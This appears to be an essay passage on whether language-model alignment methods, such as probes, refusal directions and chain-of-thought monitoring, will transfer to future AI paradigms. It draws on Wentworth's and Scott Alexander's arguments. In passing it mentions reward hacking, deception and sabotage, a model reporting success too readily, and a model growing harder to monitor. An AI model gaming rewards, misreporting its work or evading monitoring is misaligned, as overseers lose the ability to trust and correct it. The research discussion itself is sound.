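A new kind of system might generalise differently. A questionnaire that reliably picks out language models that flatter users might predict nothing about another system's behaviour, even if that system could fill it in. Researchers would then get results from rerunning it without knowing what they meant.

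The experiments so far support a weaker version of the claim that research methods carry over to other kinds of model. A harm probe that transferred from Llama to Falcon-Mamba is consistent with shared representations, but only among models trained on human text. Repeating an experiment exactly can mislead, because the usual place to measure a refusal direction was the wrong one in Falcon-Mamba. Some tests of behaviour also need to change. A question-and-answer test can't run on V-JEPA 2, and a test of an agent that learns has to include the agent's history.

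Anthropic found that reducing reward hacking also reduced deception and sabotage, and an OpenAI employee took this as serious evidence that alignment is solvable. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* responds that reading the chain of thought won't work on systems without natural language, that current interpretability might not apply to other architectures, and that researchers might be "back at square one". It accepts that today's models could help with the research.

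Language models will probably help to build their successors and may also monitor them, so people who know how language models fail would still be needed to check that work. A language model that reports success too readily, for example, would be a poor judge of whether its successor was safe.

### Wentworth's case for looking further ahead

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, advises researchers to look for principles simple and general enough to hold after the foundations change. His example is Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem, which links each symmetry in the laws of physics to a conserved quantity. If the laws are the same everywhere in space, for instance, momentum is conserved. Noether proved the theorem only for classical physics, but the principle still held when quantum mechanics replaced that framework, and it helped physicists find the new laws.

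He also cites five years at start-ups. A company typically had about two years to show results, and most of its code was obsolete within a year. Knowledge about its users lasted, as did the occasional well-designed piece of software. He thinks AI research has a similar rhythm, and wrote that the next paradigm change was less than five years away.

Wentworth cited Chris Olah's team as a warning, since it had recently started almost from scratch on transformers after years of work on image networks. One reader objected that the idea of circuits had carried over well, and the record of that move mostly supports the objection. The five years Wentworth gave are also nearly over, and the most capable models are still transformers or close relatives of them, though developers have changed much about how they train them.

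A critic questioned whether research fields usually have one central problem that a new paradigm solves. In machine learning, people improve the data, the attention mechanism and the training algorithm separately. The gains mostly multiply, and this kind of work stays useful for a long time. Wentworth answered that such fields have already solved their central problem and alignment hasn't, so improvements to its present methods are unlikely to carry over to whatever solves that problem. According to *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, he once guessed that alignment was "maybe 3" paradigms away from the right one.

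Wentworth and his critic differ most over who will adapt alignment research to a new paradigm. Wentworth considers it extremely obvious that changes will overturn a large part of current alignment work at some point before superintelligence. His critic thinks people may have handed research over to AI systems by then, and that those systems could adapt it. Wentworth replies that people would first have to recognise whether the AI's research would hold up under the new paradigm. If they couldn't, they might accept work that looked good but failed when it mattered.

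This reply is also a reason not to leave the reruns to coding assistants. An assistant could have repeated the original scratchpad experiment on Llama and reported that base-model thoughts decoded correctly 30.7% of the time. But someone still had to think of measuring the base model and see that its score undermined the claim. Wentworth gives little help in choosing principles, though. He mostly advises trusting one's instincts and favouring simple, general principles, but researchers' instincts about what would last were often wrong when transformers arrived.

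### How distant a successor would be

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander addresses people who think that language models will never match human abilities, so the danger is remote. He draws AI's history as a family tree, with neural networks dating from the 1950s, networks with several layers from 1967, modern deep learning from 2010, transformers from 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback from 2022 and long chains of thought from 2024. A new kind of AI would branch off at one of these points.

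He expects the successor to branch off late. The human brain is a neural network, so a successor will very probably be one too, and deep learning seems a reasonable way to reproduce the brain's learning on computers. Even the sceptics think the field went wrong with language models, rather than with deep learning. LeCun thinks the first human-level AI may come from deep learning, and the psychologist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

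To estimate the date, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, which *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends as the default when people know nothing about a process: it will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In its usual form, if something has lasted t years, the chance that it ends within the next s years is

s / (t + s).

Transformers are nine years old, so the chance of an equally large advance is 3 / (9 + 3) = 25% within three years and 50% within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which was 16 years old, the chance is 25% within a little over five years and 50% within 16.

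Alexander treats these as upper bounds, because the number of AI researchers is growing very fast. The rule is still a very weak guide. It is meant for cases where people know nothing, and people know something about AI, including that several alternatives already exist. It also depends on which events are on the list, and people tend to remember more of the recent ones.

His argument that the successor will be a neural network is convincing, but it implies less about how much of researchers' knowledge would carry over than it seems to. Researchers could still record activations, remove parts and run probes. But V-JEPA 2 and the chess networks that learned without human games are also neural networks that don't produce text. The brain is a poor guide to the other premises, since it keeps learning throughout life and does most of its computation without words.

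Alexander's rule gives much shorter times when applied to single assumptions instead of whole architectures. Chat assistants trained on human feedback are four years old, and long written reasoning is two. The rule therefore gives an even chance of a comparable change to the way models reason within two years. This estimate is no more reliable than his, but it is plausible that newer practices will change first. GPT-6 Astra has already become harder to monitor, while pretraining on human text looks secure for now.

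Alexander also argues that laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep improving, and that they will try the alternatives they already have once that improvement stops. But speed and cost can lead a company to try an alternative earlier, as Inception's diffusion models show.

Five years passed between the introduction of the transformer and ChatGPT, and developers spent most of that time building bigger models. The computing power to train large models now exists, so a laboratory could train a new design at full size soon after inventing it. Alignment researchers had years to study small transformers before anyone relied on large ones, but they may have only months to redo their measurements on the next design.
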